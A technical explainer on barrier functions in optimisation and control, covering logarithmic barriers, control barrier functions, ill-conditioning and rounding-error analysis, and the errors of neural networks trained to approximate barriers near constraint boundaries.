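# Learned barrier functions and their errors near constraint boundaries

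## Constraints, barrier functions and the part a neural network replaces

A barrier function is a mathematical tool for keeping something, such as an optimisation algorithm's successive guesses or the state of a moving car or drone, inside a permitted region. Barrier functions date from the 1950s. More recently, engineers have trained neural networks (functions with many adjustable parameters, which an algorithm fits to data) to replace barriers that have no known formula or take too much computation. A trained network only approximates a barrier, and the barrier matters most at the edge of the region, where a small error can decide whether a constraint holds.

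Solving an optimisation problem means finding the point x, usually a list of numbers, at which an objective f(x) is smallest, subject to constraints of the form c(x) ≥ 0. The points that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible region. The constraint boundary consists of the points where c(x) = 0, and the gap s is the distance from a point to that boundary. The gradient ∇f is the vector of slopes of f along each coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and it describes how sharply f curves.

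### The barrier in optimisation: a term that goes to infinity

If the objective keeps falling beyond the boundary, an algorithm for unconstrained minimisation will run straight out of the feasible region. A barrier method prevents this by adding a term to the objective. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, list what the term should do: depend only on the constraints, be as smooth as they are inside the region, and grow without bound as a point nears the boundary. Carroll proposed the inverse 1/c(x) in 1961. The predominant choice today is the logarithmic barrier, which turns the problem into minimising

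B(x, μ) = f(x) − μ Σ ln cᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the constraints and the barrier parameter μ > 0 sets the weight of the new term. For very small μ the function B is nearly the same as f, except close to the boundary. The method minimises B for a sequence of ever smaller values of μ, and in well-behaved problems the minimisers trace a path to a solution of the original problem. A penalty differs in being a finite cost, which a large enough gain in the objective can outweigh.

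One variable is enough to show where the minimiser ends up. Take the problem of minimising −g·x subject to x ≤ 1, with g > 0. The objective pulls x to the right with constant strength g, and a wall stands at x = 1. The constraint function is c(x) = 1 − x, which here is also the gap. With the barrier −μ ln(1−x) added, the function and its derivative are

B(x, μ) = −g·x − μ ln(1 − x),

B′(x, μ) = −g + μ/(1 − x).

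The derivative is zero when the gap to the wall, 1 − x, equals μ/g. This is the only minimum because the second derivative, μ/(1 − x)², is positive everywhere to the left of the wall. With g = 1, the minimiser is x = 0.9 for μ = 0.1 and x = 0.999 for μ = 0.001. Doubling the pull g halves the gap. The minimiser reaches the true solution, x = 1, only in the limit as μ goes to zero.

The slope of the barrier holds the point in place. At gap s the slope is μ/s, and at the minimiser it equals g. The same balance holds in many dimensions. Forsgren and colleagues show that the gradient of B is ∇f − Σ (μ/cᵢ)∇cᵢ, so at a minimiser the quotients μ/cᵢ act as Lagrange multipliers, the weights with which the constraints balance the gradient of the objective at a true solution. In the wall problem, the curvature at the minimiser is g²/μ. It grows without limit as μ shrinks, which causes the ill-conditioning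 for which barrier methods were long notorious.

### The barrier in control: a certificate that is zero at the edge

Control theory uses the same word for a different object. A controlled system has a state x (positions, speeds, angles) that changes over time according to

ẋ = F(x, u),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the input, which the controller picks from a set U of admissible inputs. The designer specifies a constraint set in which the state must remain. Being inside that set now does not suffice. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not yet hit anything, but no input can save it.

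Suppose the car is at distance d from the wall, moves towards it at speed v, and can brake at a deceleration of at most a. It can stop in time only if d ≥ v²/(2a). If we define h = d − v²/(2a), the states from which the car can avoid a collision are those where h ≥ 0, and they form a smaller set than the constraint set d ≥ 0. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes such a set numerically for a simulated car on a race track, and the set shrinks away from the track's edge as speed increases.

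What the designer wants from the safe set S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is forward invariance, the property that every trajectory starting in the set stays in it. Checking all trajectories is hopeless. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found in 1942 that a condition at individual points is enough, in a German-language paper of which Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, give an English version. In its modern form for systems with inputs, and for a differentiable h whose gradient is nowhere zero on the edge, a controller can keep the state in S if and only if, at every x with h(x) = 0, some input u in U satisfies

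ḣ(x, u) = ⟨∇h(x), F(x, u)⟩ ≥ 0.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Geometrically, the velocity at the edge must point inward or along the edge.

The theorem's conditions matter when h is learned. For example, h(x) = −x³ describes the set x ≤ 0. If the state moves with ẋ = 1, then at the boundary x = 0 the gradient of h is zero, so ḣ = 0 and the inequality holds, but the state immediately leaves the set. The dynamics also need some regularity. Nagumo's basic theorem guarantees that at least one trajectory stays in the set. A later theorem in the same paper extends this to every trajectory, provided that the velocity at a point just outside the set differs from the velocity at the nearest point in the set by at most a constant times the distance between them. This constant is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast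 a function can change per unit of distance.

Nagumo's condition applies only on the edge, and a controller has to start braking earlier. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the extension to the whole set that is now standard. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, for every x in S,

max over u in U of ⟨∇h(x), F(x, u)⟩ ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly far inside the set, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, and the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. If α(h) = γh for a constant γ > 0, a controller that satisfies the inequality keeps h(t) at or above h(0)e^(−γt), so h stays positive if it starts positive.

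For the braking car, a deceleration b gives ḣ = −v(1 − b/a), so the inequality requires b ≥ a(1 − γh/v). At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the wall is 20 metres away, the inequality requires no braking; at 15 metres it requires half the maximum, and at 10 metres the maximum. In practice, a safety filter enforces the inequality by picking, at each instant, the admissible input closest to the one the ordinary controller outputs. Ames and colleagues also point out that if the inequality holds in a region around S, with α also defined for negative values, the same controllers drive the state back into S after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

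Researchers who verified control systems in the 2000s borrowed the word "barrier" from optimisation for their barrier certificates, functions which prove that a system with a given controller never reaches its unsafe states. The first control barrier functions blew up at the boundary, like the logarithm. Researchers later adopted the present h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, largely because it remains well defined if the state leaves the set. Some authors reverse the sign. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines the safe set by h ≤ 0. A logarithmic barrier works through its steepness, whereas a CBF can be quite flat near the edge and has no protective effect until a controller enforces the inequality on its derivative.

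### What the network replaces

The most common reason for learning a barrier in control is that nobody has a formula for the safe set. Even when the constraint set is easy to describe (the car is on the track), the set of states from which the car can stay on the track may be hard to describe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set numerically on a grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang and colleagues needed about 159 million points for a car with five state variables, and they put the practical limit at around six. No universal method exists for deriving a CBF by hand, and the existing methods handle input limits poorly. In the same car benchmark, a standard hand-derived construction had a false safe rate (unsafe states that it marked as safe) of 25.5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent or less for the learned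 functions.

Here the network replaces h itself. Training typically penalises the network at sampled states where h is too low for a state labelled safe, too high for a state labelled unsafe, or violates the CBF inequality. The samples include no target values for h, and many different functions would meet these conditions. A related family of methods trains the network towards one particular function, the safety value function, which gives for each state the smallest distance to failure along the best possible future trajectory. With either approach, a low training loss is little evidence that the network is correct between the samples. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) states that minimising the loss is insufficient for safety, since violations may exist outside the training data, and pairs training with a verifier that looks for them.

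In other cases the barrier is known in principle but takes too long to evaluate. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every sampling instant to plan inputs over a number of future steps, then applies only the first, which can be too slow on a vehicle's small processor. In *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the value function of this problem, the lowest cost attainable from each state, so that the controller only has to choose one input at a time. They chose the value function over the control law because the optimal law can jump between inputs, which a continuous network cannot reproduce. Because the value function of ordinary predictive control does not show how close a state is to violating a constraint, they also added a penalty for violations and tightened the constraints by a margin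 meant to absorb the network's errors. Their guarantee assumes a bound on the uniform error, the largest error over all states in the region. Ordinary training reduces an average error, so this bound has to be established separately.

Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, had already made a similar substitution in a safety filter. Their CBF was the optimal value of a predictive optimisation problem, and replacing it with a neural network made the computation during operation independent of the prediction horizon. The resulting theorem is weaker, because it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the original set and depends on the network's error. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that the exact function is continuous and can be sampled offline. The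 network can therefore be trained by regression on exact values.

Sometimes even the constraint is unknown, and the designer has to fit c to examples. For instance, a robot may have to infer from human demonstrations which movements the people around it would find unacceptable. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) obtains negative examples by simulating random inputs and keeping the trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator acted optimally, these trajectories must have broken a constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken one of them. However, examples rarely identify a single constraint. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), infinitely many constraints often explain the same demonstration, and in a cluttered home a robot arm cannot plan around all of them at once.

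After training, engineers can test a learned h against the CBF inequality if a model of the dynamics exists, and a learned value function against the exact optimisation at any chosen state. They can test a learned c only against more labelled data. If the fitted boundary is in the wrong place, the system may violate the real constraint even when it provably never leaves the region c(x) ≥ 0.

### Three strengths of guarantee

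Claims that a learned barrier is "safe" can mean very different things. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the required inequality holds at every state on the boundary of the safe set, or throughout the set, not just at the sampled ones. Even this guarantee applies only to a model of the system, and it no longer applies if the real dynamics differ from the model by more than the proof allows.

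Simulation can give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. An engineer draws N starting states at random from the claimed safe set and simulates the system from each. If none fail and (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new state drawn the same way fails is at most ε. For ε = 1 per cent and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes 2,292 simulations. Wang and colleagues used a version that tolerates some failures to certify learned barriers for a model racing car, with the same ε and β and a million starting states, simulating two seconds of driving from each. The guarantee limits only the share of states that fail, so a small cluster of bad states could remain at the edge of the set. It also no longer holds if the car in use meets states from a different distribution.

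The weakest is safety observed only in tests. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar scale, in which constraints always hold, hold with probability p, or are only "encouraged", for instance by a penalty. Its lowest level describes how the designer imposed the constraint, whereas "observed in tests" describes the evidence that it holds. For a controller trained with a penalty, tests are often the strongest evidence available. By the formula above, 100 independent trials without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate of nearly 3 per cent. They are also weak evidence about the next network trained by the same procedure. In the racing benchmark, one method avoided collisions in every trial for all random seeds except one, and the network from that seed crashed in 6 per cent of its trials.

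## How a logarithmic barrier behaves close to the boundary

Near the constraint boundary, a logarithmic barrier becomes steeper and more sharply curved at rates that depend only on the gap s and the barrier parameter μ. The rapid growth in curvature was a major reason researchers gave up barrier methods in the 1970s. They later found that it did much less harm than they had feared, because of the direction of the resulting errors.

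### Slope and curvature

Close to the boundary, a smooth constraint function is nearly linear, so its value at gap s is c ≈ ‖∇c‖s, where ‖∇c‖ is the length of its gradient. The gradient of the barrier term, −(μ/c)∇c, therefore has length about μ/s, as in the wall problem. This slope does not depend on how the designer scaled the constraint, because writing 10c(x) ≥ 0 instead of c(x) ≥ 0 only adds a constant to the logarithm.

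Differentiating again gives the Hessian of the barrier term:

(μ/c²)∇c∇cᵀ − (μ/c)∇²c.

The matrix ∇c∇cᵀ acts only along ∇c, perpendicular to the boundary, and contributes a curvature of μ‖∇c‖²/c² = μ/s² in that direction. The term with ∇²c comes from the bending of the boundary and grows only like μ/s. Halving the gap therefore doubles the slope and quadruples the curvature. For μ = 0.001 the numbers are:

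| Gap s | Barrier value −μ ln s | Slope μ/s | Curvature μ/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 10 | 100,000 |

Over this range the curvature grows a millionfold and the slope a thousandfold, but the value only fourfold. The value goes to infinity at the boundary, but so slowly that it is still only 0.23 at a gap of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This is a problem for a neural network or other model fitted to the barrier's values, because the barrier's slope balances the gradient of the objective.

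### One steep direction for each active constraint

With more than one variable, the barrier is steep across the boundary and flat along it. Take the problem of minimising −x₁ + x₂²/2 subject to x₁ ≤ 1, whose solution is (1, 0). The barrier function is

B(x, μ) = −x₁ + x₂²/2 − μ ln(1 − x₁).

The gradient of the barrier objective, (−1 + μ/(1 − x₁), x₂), is zero at x₁ = 1 − μ and x₂ = 0. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries μ/(1 − x₁)² and 1. At the minimiser the first entry equals 1/μ, so for μ = 0.001 the Hessian is diag(1000, 1).

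The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and it bounds how much solving a linear system with that matrix can magnify relative errors. The Hessian's condition number here is 1,000. Near the minimiser, the curves on which B is constant are ellipses about 32 times as long along the wall as across it. Gradient descent, which steps against the gradient by a fixed multiple of its length, converges slowly on this shape. Its step size has to stay below 0.002 to avoid overshooting in the narrow direction, so it needs more than a thousand steps to reduce an error in x₂ tenfold. Newton's method avoids this problem by dividing the gradient by the curvature in each direction, but it has to solve a linear system with the ill-conditioned Hessian at every step.

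The example is typical of problems with n variables and m active constraints, where m is between 1 and n − 1. A constraint is active at a solution if it holds with equality. Near the minimiser of the barrier function, μ/c for an active constraint is close to its Lagrange multiplier λ, so the factor μ/c² in the Hessian is close to λ²/μ. Each active constraint therefore adds a very large curvature along its own gradient. The barrier adds no large curvature in the remaining n − m directions, which are tangent to all the active boundaries.

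Forsgren and colleagues state this as a theorem about the eigenvalues of the Hessian of B, which are the curvatures of B along a set of perpendicular directions determined by the matrix. Near the solution, where the smallest active constraint value is of order μ, the Hessian has m eigenvalues of order 1/μ and n − m of order 1, so its condition number is of order 1/μ. ("Of order 1/μ" means between two fixed positive multiples of 1/μ once μ is small enough.) The n − m small eigenvalues differ by at most order μ from the curvatures of the Lagrangian (the objective minus each constraint times its multiplier) along the active boundaries. These curvatures indicate whether an algorithm is approaching a true minimum, and the Hessian still contains them even though it is nearly singular.

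Ill-conditioning occurs when the curvature is much larger in some directions than in others, and a large Hessian alone does not cause it. For example, in the problem of minimising −x₁ − x₂ with both variables at most 1, m = n = 2 and the Hessian at the minimiser is diag(1000, 1000), so the condition number is 1.

The theorem also assumes that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction along the active boundaries, and that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. The last condition, strict complementarity, means that slightly relaxing any active constraint would lower the minimum. Minimising x²/2 subject to x ≥ 0 violates it because the unconstrained minimum lies on the boundary. The barrier minimiser is then x = √μ, where the curvature 1 + μ/x² equals 2 for every μ. This avoids the ill-conditioning but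 makes the minimiser much less accurate. With μ = 10⁻⁶, the gap is 10⁻³, whereas a constraint with multiplier 1 would have a gap of about 10⁻⁶.

Conditioning gets worse when a point is much closer to the boundary than the minimiser is. In the two-variable example, the condition number at gap s is μ/s² once s is below √μ. With μ = 0.001, it is 1,000 at the minimiser, 100,000 at a tenth of that gap and ten million at a hundredth, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Forsgren and colleagues think this justifies the old practice of keeping iterates (the successive points that an algorithm visits) from getting too close to the boundary, and they consider the practice still valid.

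### Where Newton's method can be trusted

Newton's method replaces a function with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The quadratic's curvature is constant, but the barrier's curvature quadruples each time the gap to the boundary halves, so the approximation is good only for moves that are short compared with the gap.

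The wall problem shows exactly how far the method can be trusted. Newton's method subtracts the slope of the barrier function divided by its curvature. With a pull of strength g towards the wall, this gives the new gap

s − (g − μ/s)·s²/μ = 2s − g·s²/μ.

Let r be the ratio of the current gap to the correct one, μ/g. A full Newton step changes the ratio to r(2 − r), whose distance from 1 is (1 − r)². An error of 10 per cent shrinks to 1 per cent in one step and to 0.01 per cent in the next. If r is 2, the step lands on the boundary, and if r is larger, it lands outside the feasible region, where the logarithm is undefined. Full Newton steps therefore converge here only from gaps smaller than 2μ/g, a range that shrinks in proportion to μ. More generally, according to Forsgren and colleagues, the region around the minimiser from which Newton's method converges has a radius of order μ.

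Starting too close to the boundary is safe but slow. When r, the ratio of the current gap to the correct gap, is small, the next ratio is nearly 2r, so each step roughly doubles the gap. A point at a thousandth of the correct gap needs about ten steps to reach the right order of magnitude.

A barrier method leaves the safe zone by design each time it reduces μ sharply. For g = 1 and μ = 0.01, the minimiser is x = 0.99. Reducing μ to 0.001 makes the correct gap a tenth of the current one, so r = 10. The Newton step then has length 0.09, nine times the distance to the boundary, and lands at x = 1.08. Forsgren and colleagues derive the same factor of nine for general problems when μ is reduced tenfold.

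Practical algorithms shorten such a step. With linear constraints, a common rule limits it to 99 per cent of the distance to the boundary. In the example, the shortened step leaves the point at a tenth of the correct gap for the new μ. Six more Newton steps bring it to within about 0.1 per cent of that gap, so one reduction of μ takes seven steps in total.

Primal-dual methods, the most popular interior-point methods today, avoid most of this waste. They treat the multiplier λ as a separate unknown and apply Newton's method to the two equations λ = g and sλ = μ, neither of which involves division by s. Starting from s = 0.01 and λ = 1, with the new μ = 0.001, the method reaches s = 0.001 in one step. On harder problems the step is not exact, but it still has about the right length and points along the path that the minimisers follow as μ decreases.

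The rapidly changing curvature also makes it hard to prove how many steps a barrier method needs. Standard proofs for second-order methods require a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, but Hamad and Hinder (2026) point out in *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization* that the Hessian of a logarithmic barrier has none. A constant can exist if we consider only points where B is no higher than at the start, but it can grow exponentially with 1/μ because the logarithm grows slowly. If the barrier term is at most M, the gap can still be as small as e^(−M/μ), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for M = 0.1 and μ = 0.001.

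For linear constraints, the logarithmic barrier has a different property, self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change relative to the curvature itself and gives strong bounds on the number of steps. The barrier for general nonlinear constraints does not have this property, even in convex problems. Hamad and Hinder prove that a version of Newton's method finds a point within ε of the optimal value in about ε^(−2/3) steps, up to logarithmic factors, for convex problems with sufficiently smooth objectives and constraints. Their method adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian and shortens the step whenever B does not fall enough. The result assumes exact function values and derivatives.

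### Abandonment and return

In the late 1960s, Freerk Lootsma and Walter Murray showed independently that, at points on the path of minimisers, the Hessian of a barrier function generally becomes more ill-conditioned as μ falls, and singular in the limit. In *Some properties of the Hessian of the logarithmic barrier function* (1994), Margaret Wright found that the ill-conditioning generally extends over an entire region near the solution, so an algorithm cannot avoid it by moving slightly off the path.

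Gould (1986), in *On the Accurate Determination of Search Directions for Simple Differentiate Penalty Functions*, recalls that researchers at the time thought this ill-conditioning catastrophic, because a straightforward Newton method has to solve many linear systems with this matrix. During the 1970s they turned to other ways of handling constraints, such as augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine a penalty with estimates of the multipliers and do not need the penalty weight to go to its limit. They also switched because the newer methods seemed more efficient. By the early 1980s, according to Forsgren and colleagues, almost everyone in the field regarded barrier methods as obsolete.

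Gould addressed the ill-conditioning by solving a larger system with an extra unknown for each constraint. The matrix of this system stays well-conditioned if the original problem is well-behaved. For the two-variable example at its minimiser, the barrier version replaces diag(1000, 1) with a matrix whose rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0.001). This lowers the condition number from 1,000 to about 1.001, though eliminating the third unknown recovers the original Newton equations exactly. At least part of the ill-conditioning therefore comes from how the equations are written.

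In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced a method for linear programming (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) that ran in polynomial time and, he said, 50 times faster than the simplex method, which had dominated the field since 1947. A year later other researchers showed that his method was formally equivalent to a logarithmic barrier method. Interest in barriers revived at once, and users of the new methods kept finding that their solutions were almost always much more accurate than the theory of the 1960s would predict from the condition numbers.

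### Why the rounding errors do little harm

In double precision, the relative error of a single operation, the unit roundoff u, is about 10⁻¹⁶. In the two-variable example with μ = 10⁻⁸, the constraint value c = 1 − x₁ is also about 10⁻⁸. Computing c subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so their leading digits cancel, and an absolute error of about 10⁻¹⁶ becomes a relative error of about 10⁻⁸ in c. The standard bound on the relative error in the Newton step multiplies this error by the condition number of the Hessian, which is 10⁸. The result is about 1, so the computed step may have no correct digits.

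The actual step is far better than that, for reasons that one can trace through the calculation:

1. The error in c enters the gradient only through the term −(μ/c)∇c. An error of size ε changes μ/c by about (μ/c²)ε, and the resulting error in the gradient points along ∇c, straight across the boundary. In the example its size is 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁸, much larger than an ordinary rounding error.
2. In that same direction, the Hessian has the curvature μ/c², here 10⁸. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so the factor μ/c² cancels and leaves an error of ε = 10⁻¹⁶ in the step. The effect is the same as if someone had moved the wall by 10⁻¹⁶.
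3. The error in c also changes the Hessian, by a relative amount of about 2ε/c, again only across the boundary. The step in this direction is normally no longer than the gap, which is about c, and the error that results is therefore of order ε too.
4. Along the boundary the curvature is of order 1 and nothing damps the errors. But c has no influence there. The errors come from evaluating ordinary quantities such as x₂ and are of order u to begin with.

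The error in the Newton step depends on the direction of the gradient error. Here the gradient error of 10⁻⁸ is perpendicular to the boundary, and the step is wrong by only 10⁻¹⁶. If the gradient error had been parallel to the boundary, Newton's method would not have reduced it, and the step would have been wrong by 10⁻⁸.

Solving the linear system adds errors of its own, which do not have this convenient structure. Forsgren and colleagues quote a bound that covers everything together. If p is the exact Newton step, p̃ the computed one and δ the distance scale of the point from the solution, then

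‖p̃ − p‖ ≤ O(u) + ‖p‖·O(u/δ),

where O(u) stands for at most a constant times u. Near the solution a step is typically about as long as δ, so the total error is a modest multiple of the unit roundoff. The bound holds under the following assumptions:

- At the solution, the active constraints have linearly independent gradients and positive multipliers, and the Lagrangian curves upwards along their boundaries.
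- The barrier parameter is small, and the current point lies strictly inside the feasible region, near the solution, with its smallest active constraint value of order μ.
- That value is large enough compared with the unit roundoff for the factorisation of the Hessian to run to completion.
- The errors in the constraint values are those of cancellation in floating-point arithmetic.
- The algorithm solves the Newton equations by a backward-stable direct method, one whose answer is the exact answer to a slightly altered system, and the factorisation does not make rounding errors grow much.
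- The step is not much shorter than δ.

Under these conditions, switching to a well-conditioned system like Gould's is unlikely to give a more accurate step, because that system's right-hand side already contains errors of order u close to the solution. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that classical barrier methods are inefficient because the step after each reduction of μ is too long, not because of ill-conditioning.

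The requirement of a direct method matters for very large problems, where factorising the Hessian may take too much time or memory. Iterative solvers such as the conjugate-gradient method improve an approximate solution step by step, but ill-conditioning usually slows them down. *Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization* (Gould, 1999) therefore proposes preconditioners (transformations that make the system easier to solve) that isolate the dominant cause of the ill-conditioning, and a form of iterative refinement to keep the method stable.

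Stephen Wright (2001), in *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming*, reached a similar conclusion for primal-dual methods under weaker assumptions. He did not require linearly independent constraint gradients, only a direction that leads from the solution into the interior of all active constraints at once. For example, a point may have to lie inside two discs of different sizes whose edges touch at the solution and have the same normal there. Infinitely many pairs of multipliers then balance the objective.

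Without independence, all three of the usual forms of the linear system can become highly ill-conditioned, so there is no well-conditioned form to relate the others to. Wright found that one component of the step in the multipliers may have a large error, but that this does not affect the method's performance until μ falls to about the square root of the unit roundoff u, or 10⁻⁸ in double precision. The computed steps approach the set of solutions almost as effectively as exact ones, as long as the distance to that set stays well above u. He considered this condition hardly restrictive, since storing the problem in a computer already perturbs its solution by some multiple of u.

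His proof does need strict complementarity and what he calls centrality conditions. These require each constraint's slack (its computed distance from equality) times its multiplier to be at least a fixed fraction of the average of these products. This prevents one constraint value from getting very close to zero long before the others. The condition on the smallest constraint value plays a similar role in the result for classical barriers.

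Another group of methods avoids the limit μ → 0. A modified barrier replaces −μ ln c(x) with −μλ ln(1 + c(x)/μ), where λ is an estimate of the multiplier. At the boundary this term has the finite slope λ‖∇c‖. If λ is exact, the solution of the original problem is a minimiser for a fixed, sufficiently small μ, and the Hessian stays bounded. However, the term is defined for all c > −μ, which includes points slightly outside the feasible region. In the wall problem with g = 1, an estimate of 0.9 instead of 1 puts the minimiser 0.1μ beyond the wall. Forsgren and colleagues warn that modified barriers may be inefficient for constraints that must hold at all times.

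### When the objective is noisy

Rounding errors are tiny, and in the argument above the large ones all point across the boundary. An objective that comes from a simulation or a measurement can have much larger errors, pointing in any direction. In the wall problem, if the computed pull is g + e instead of g, the gap at the minimiser becomes μ/(g + e). For g = 1, μ = 0.001 and e = 0.02, the gap shrinks from 0.001 to about 0.00098, an error of 0.00002. The same error of 0.02 in the slope along the wall, where the curvature is 1, shifts the minimiser by 0.02. The barrier damps errors across the boundary, more strongly as μ falls, but does not damp errors along it.

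Dezfulian and Wächter (2024), in *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems*, develop this into a theory for problems whose only constraints are bounds x ≥ 0. They assume that the errors in the objective, its gradient and its Hessian stay below known or estimated limits but never vanish. They also require the logarithmic terms to be exact, which they call crucial. This is easy to arrange with simple bounds, because the constraint value is the variable itself.

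Dezfulian and Wächter change only the rule for accepting steps in a standard barrier method. The standard rule accepts a step only if the barrier function falls by a set fraction of the predicted amount. Noise can make a good step look like a bad one, so the relaxed rule allows a shortfall of slightly more than twice the error limit for the objective. They prove that, for a fixed μ, the gradient of the barrier function repeatedly falls below a threshold that goes to zero as the noise does.

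If the gradient is measured by its ordinary length, the threshold depends on the barrier's largest curvature and grows without limit as μ falls, which makes the guarantee useless. Dezfulian and Wächter instead weight the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so a given slope counts for less in a strongly curved direction. They use the same measure in a practical stopping test that detects when noise has begun to dominate the steps.

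Closer to the solution, they measure the error in each variable relative to that variable's value at the barrier minimiser. If e is the combined relative error before a full Newton step, the error afterwards is at most

M₂e² + M₁ε_H·e + M₀ε_g,

where ε_g and ε_H are the error limits for the gradient and the Hessian, and M₀, M₁ and M₂ are constants that do not depend on μ. Far from the minimiser the squared term dominates, and the method converges almost as fast as without noise. Later the term with ε_g takes over and the error stops shrinking. If the noise is small enough, the iterates enter a neighbourhood of the minimiser and never leave it again.

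Because the error is relative, this neighbourhood is extremely narrow for variables at their bounds. Dezfulian and Wächter give the example of minimising (x₁ − 1)²/2 + x₂ with both variables non-negative. The solution is (1, 0), so only the bound on x₂ is active. With ε_g = 0.02, ε_H = 0.01 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the final neighbourhood has a relative radius of about 0.05. This means x₁ can differ from 1 by about 0.05, but x₂, which is 10⁻⁶ at the minimiser, can differ from that value by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing μ further brings x₂ closer to its bound, although the noise stays the same. The algorithm can therefore identify the active constraints despite the noise, provided that strict complementarity holds.

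In a test with four variables, three of them zero at the solution, Dezfulian and Wächter set the error limits for the gradient and Hessian to 0.1 and reduced μ tenfold every 30 iterations. The three variables at their bounds approached zero with little erratic movement, while the fourth kept moving around its correct value of 1 however small μ became. They also describe an earlier interior-point method for random noise. It departs further from the standard scheme by keeping the iterates in an inner neighbourhood of the feasible region instead of limiting each step to a fraction of the distance to the boundary.

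The analysis so far does not cover errors in the constraint itself. Suppose the true boundary is at x = 1 but the algorithm places it at 1 + ε, with ε > 0. The barrier then goes to infinity at 1 + ε, and the minimiser is x = 1 + ε − μ/g. This point satisfies the true constraint as long as μ is larger than gε. Once μ falls below gε, the minimiser violates the constraint, and the violation grows towards ε as μ is reduced further. If ε is a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶, no practical value of μ comes near this threshold. If ε = 0.01 and g = 1, the minimiser violates the constraint once μ drops below 0.01.

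## What a neural network can reproduce of a barrier that goes to infinity

A barrier computed from a formula goes to infinity at the constraint boundary even if it contains small errors. A neural network trained to imitate the barrier has a finite output everywhere, including at and beyond the boundary. The optimiser follows the slope of this output, so the network is useful near the boundary only where its slope is still roughly right.

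### The Lipschitz limit

Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. The slope of the steepest piece is the network's Lipschitz constant L, which is therefore finite. Networks with smooth units such as tanh also have a finite L, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1.

A network whose slope cannot exceed L can in principle match the logarithmic barrier down to a gap of s = μ/L. At smaller gaps the barrier's slope, μ/s, is larger than L, so the network's slope is too small, whatever the training method. This error is hard to detect from the network's values. Suppose a network is exact down to the gap μ/L and continues from there with slope L. At a tenth of that gap, its value is too low by about 1.4μ, which is 0.0014 for μ = 0.001, but its slope is too small by a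 factor of ten.

In the wall problem, if the pull g is larger than L, the sum of objective and network falls everywhere, so it has no minimum on either side of the wall. If g is smaller than L, the correct minimiser lies at the gap μ/g, where the network can still be accurate. The limit is harmless if the designer knows the strongest pull that can occur and the trained network reaches a slope that steep.

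Reducing μ makes the barrier harder to fit, although it does not raise the L that the network needs. The barrier's slope rises from g/10 to g as the gap shrinks from 10μ/g to μ/g. With g = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the network has to reproduce this increase over an interval nine millionths of a unit wide, and the training data has to include points in that interval.

### Beyond the last training point

Training data tend to run out near the wall, because the barrier is undefined at the wall and a working controller avoids it. Suppose that μ = 0.01, that the training data reach down to a gap of 0.01, where the barrier's slope is 1, and that the network's output continues in a straight line from there.

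With a pull of g = 0.5, the true barrier and the learned one both hold the point at a gap of 0.02. With g = 5, the true barrier stops it at a gap of 0.002. The learned barrier's slope never exceeds 1, so the total keeps falling at a rate of at least 4 up to the wall and beyond it, and the minimiser crosses the wall. At a gap of 0.002, the learned value is 0.054 and the true value is 0.062, so comparing only the values would show an error of just 0.008.

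A theorem in Hanin's *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) supports the assumption of a straight line. It covers networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Outside the data, such a network continues the line through the last two data points, and it is nowhere steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. In the example, if the last two points are at gaps of 0.011 and 0.01, the slope at the wall is 0.95. Hanin considers it plausible that ordinary training with a slight preference for small weights ends up at such a network, but leaves this open.

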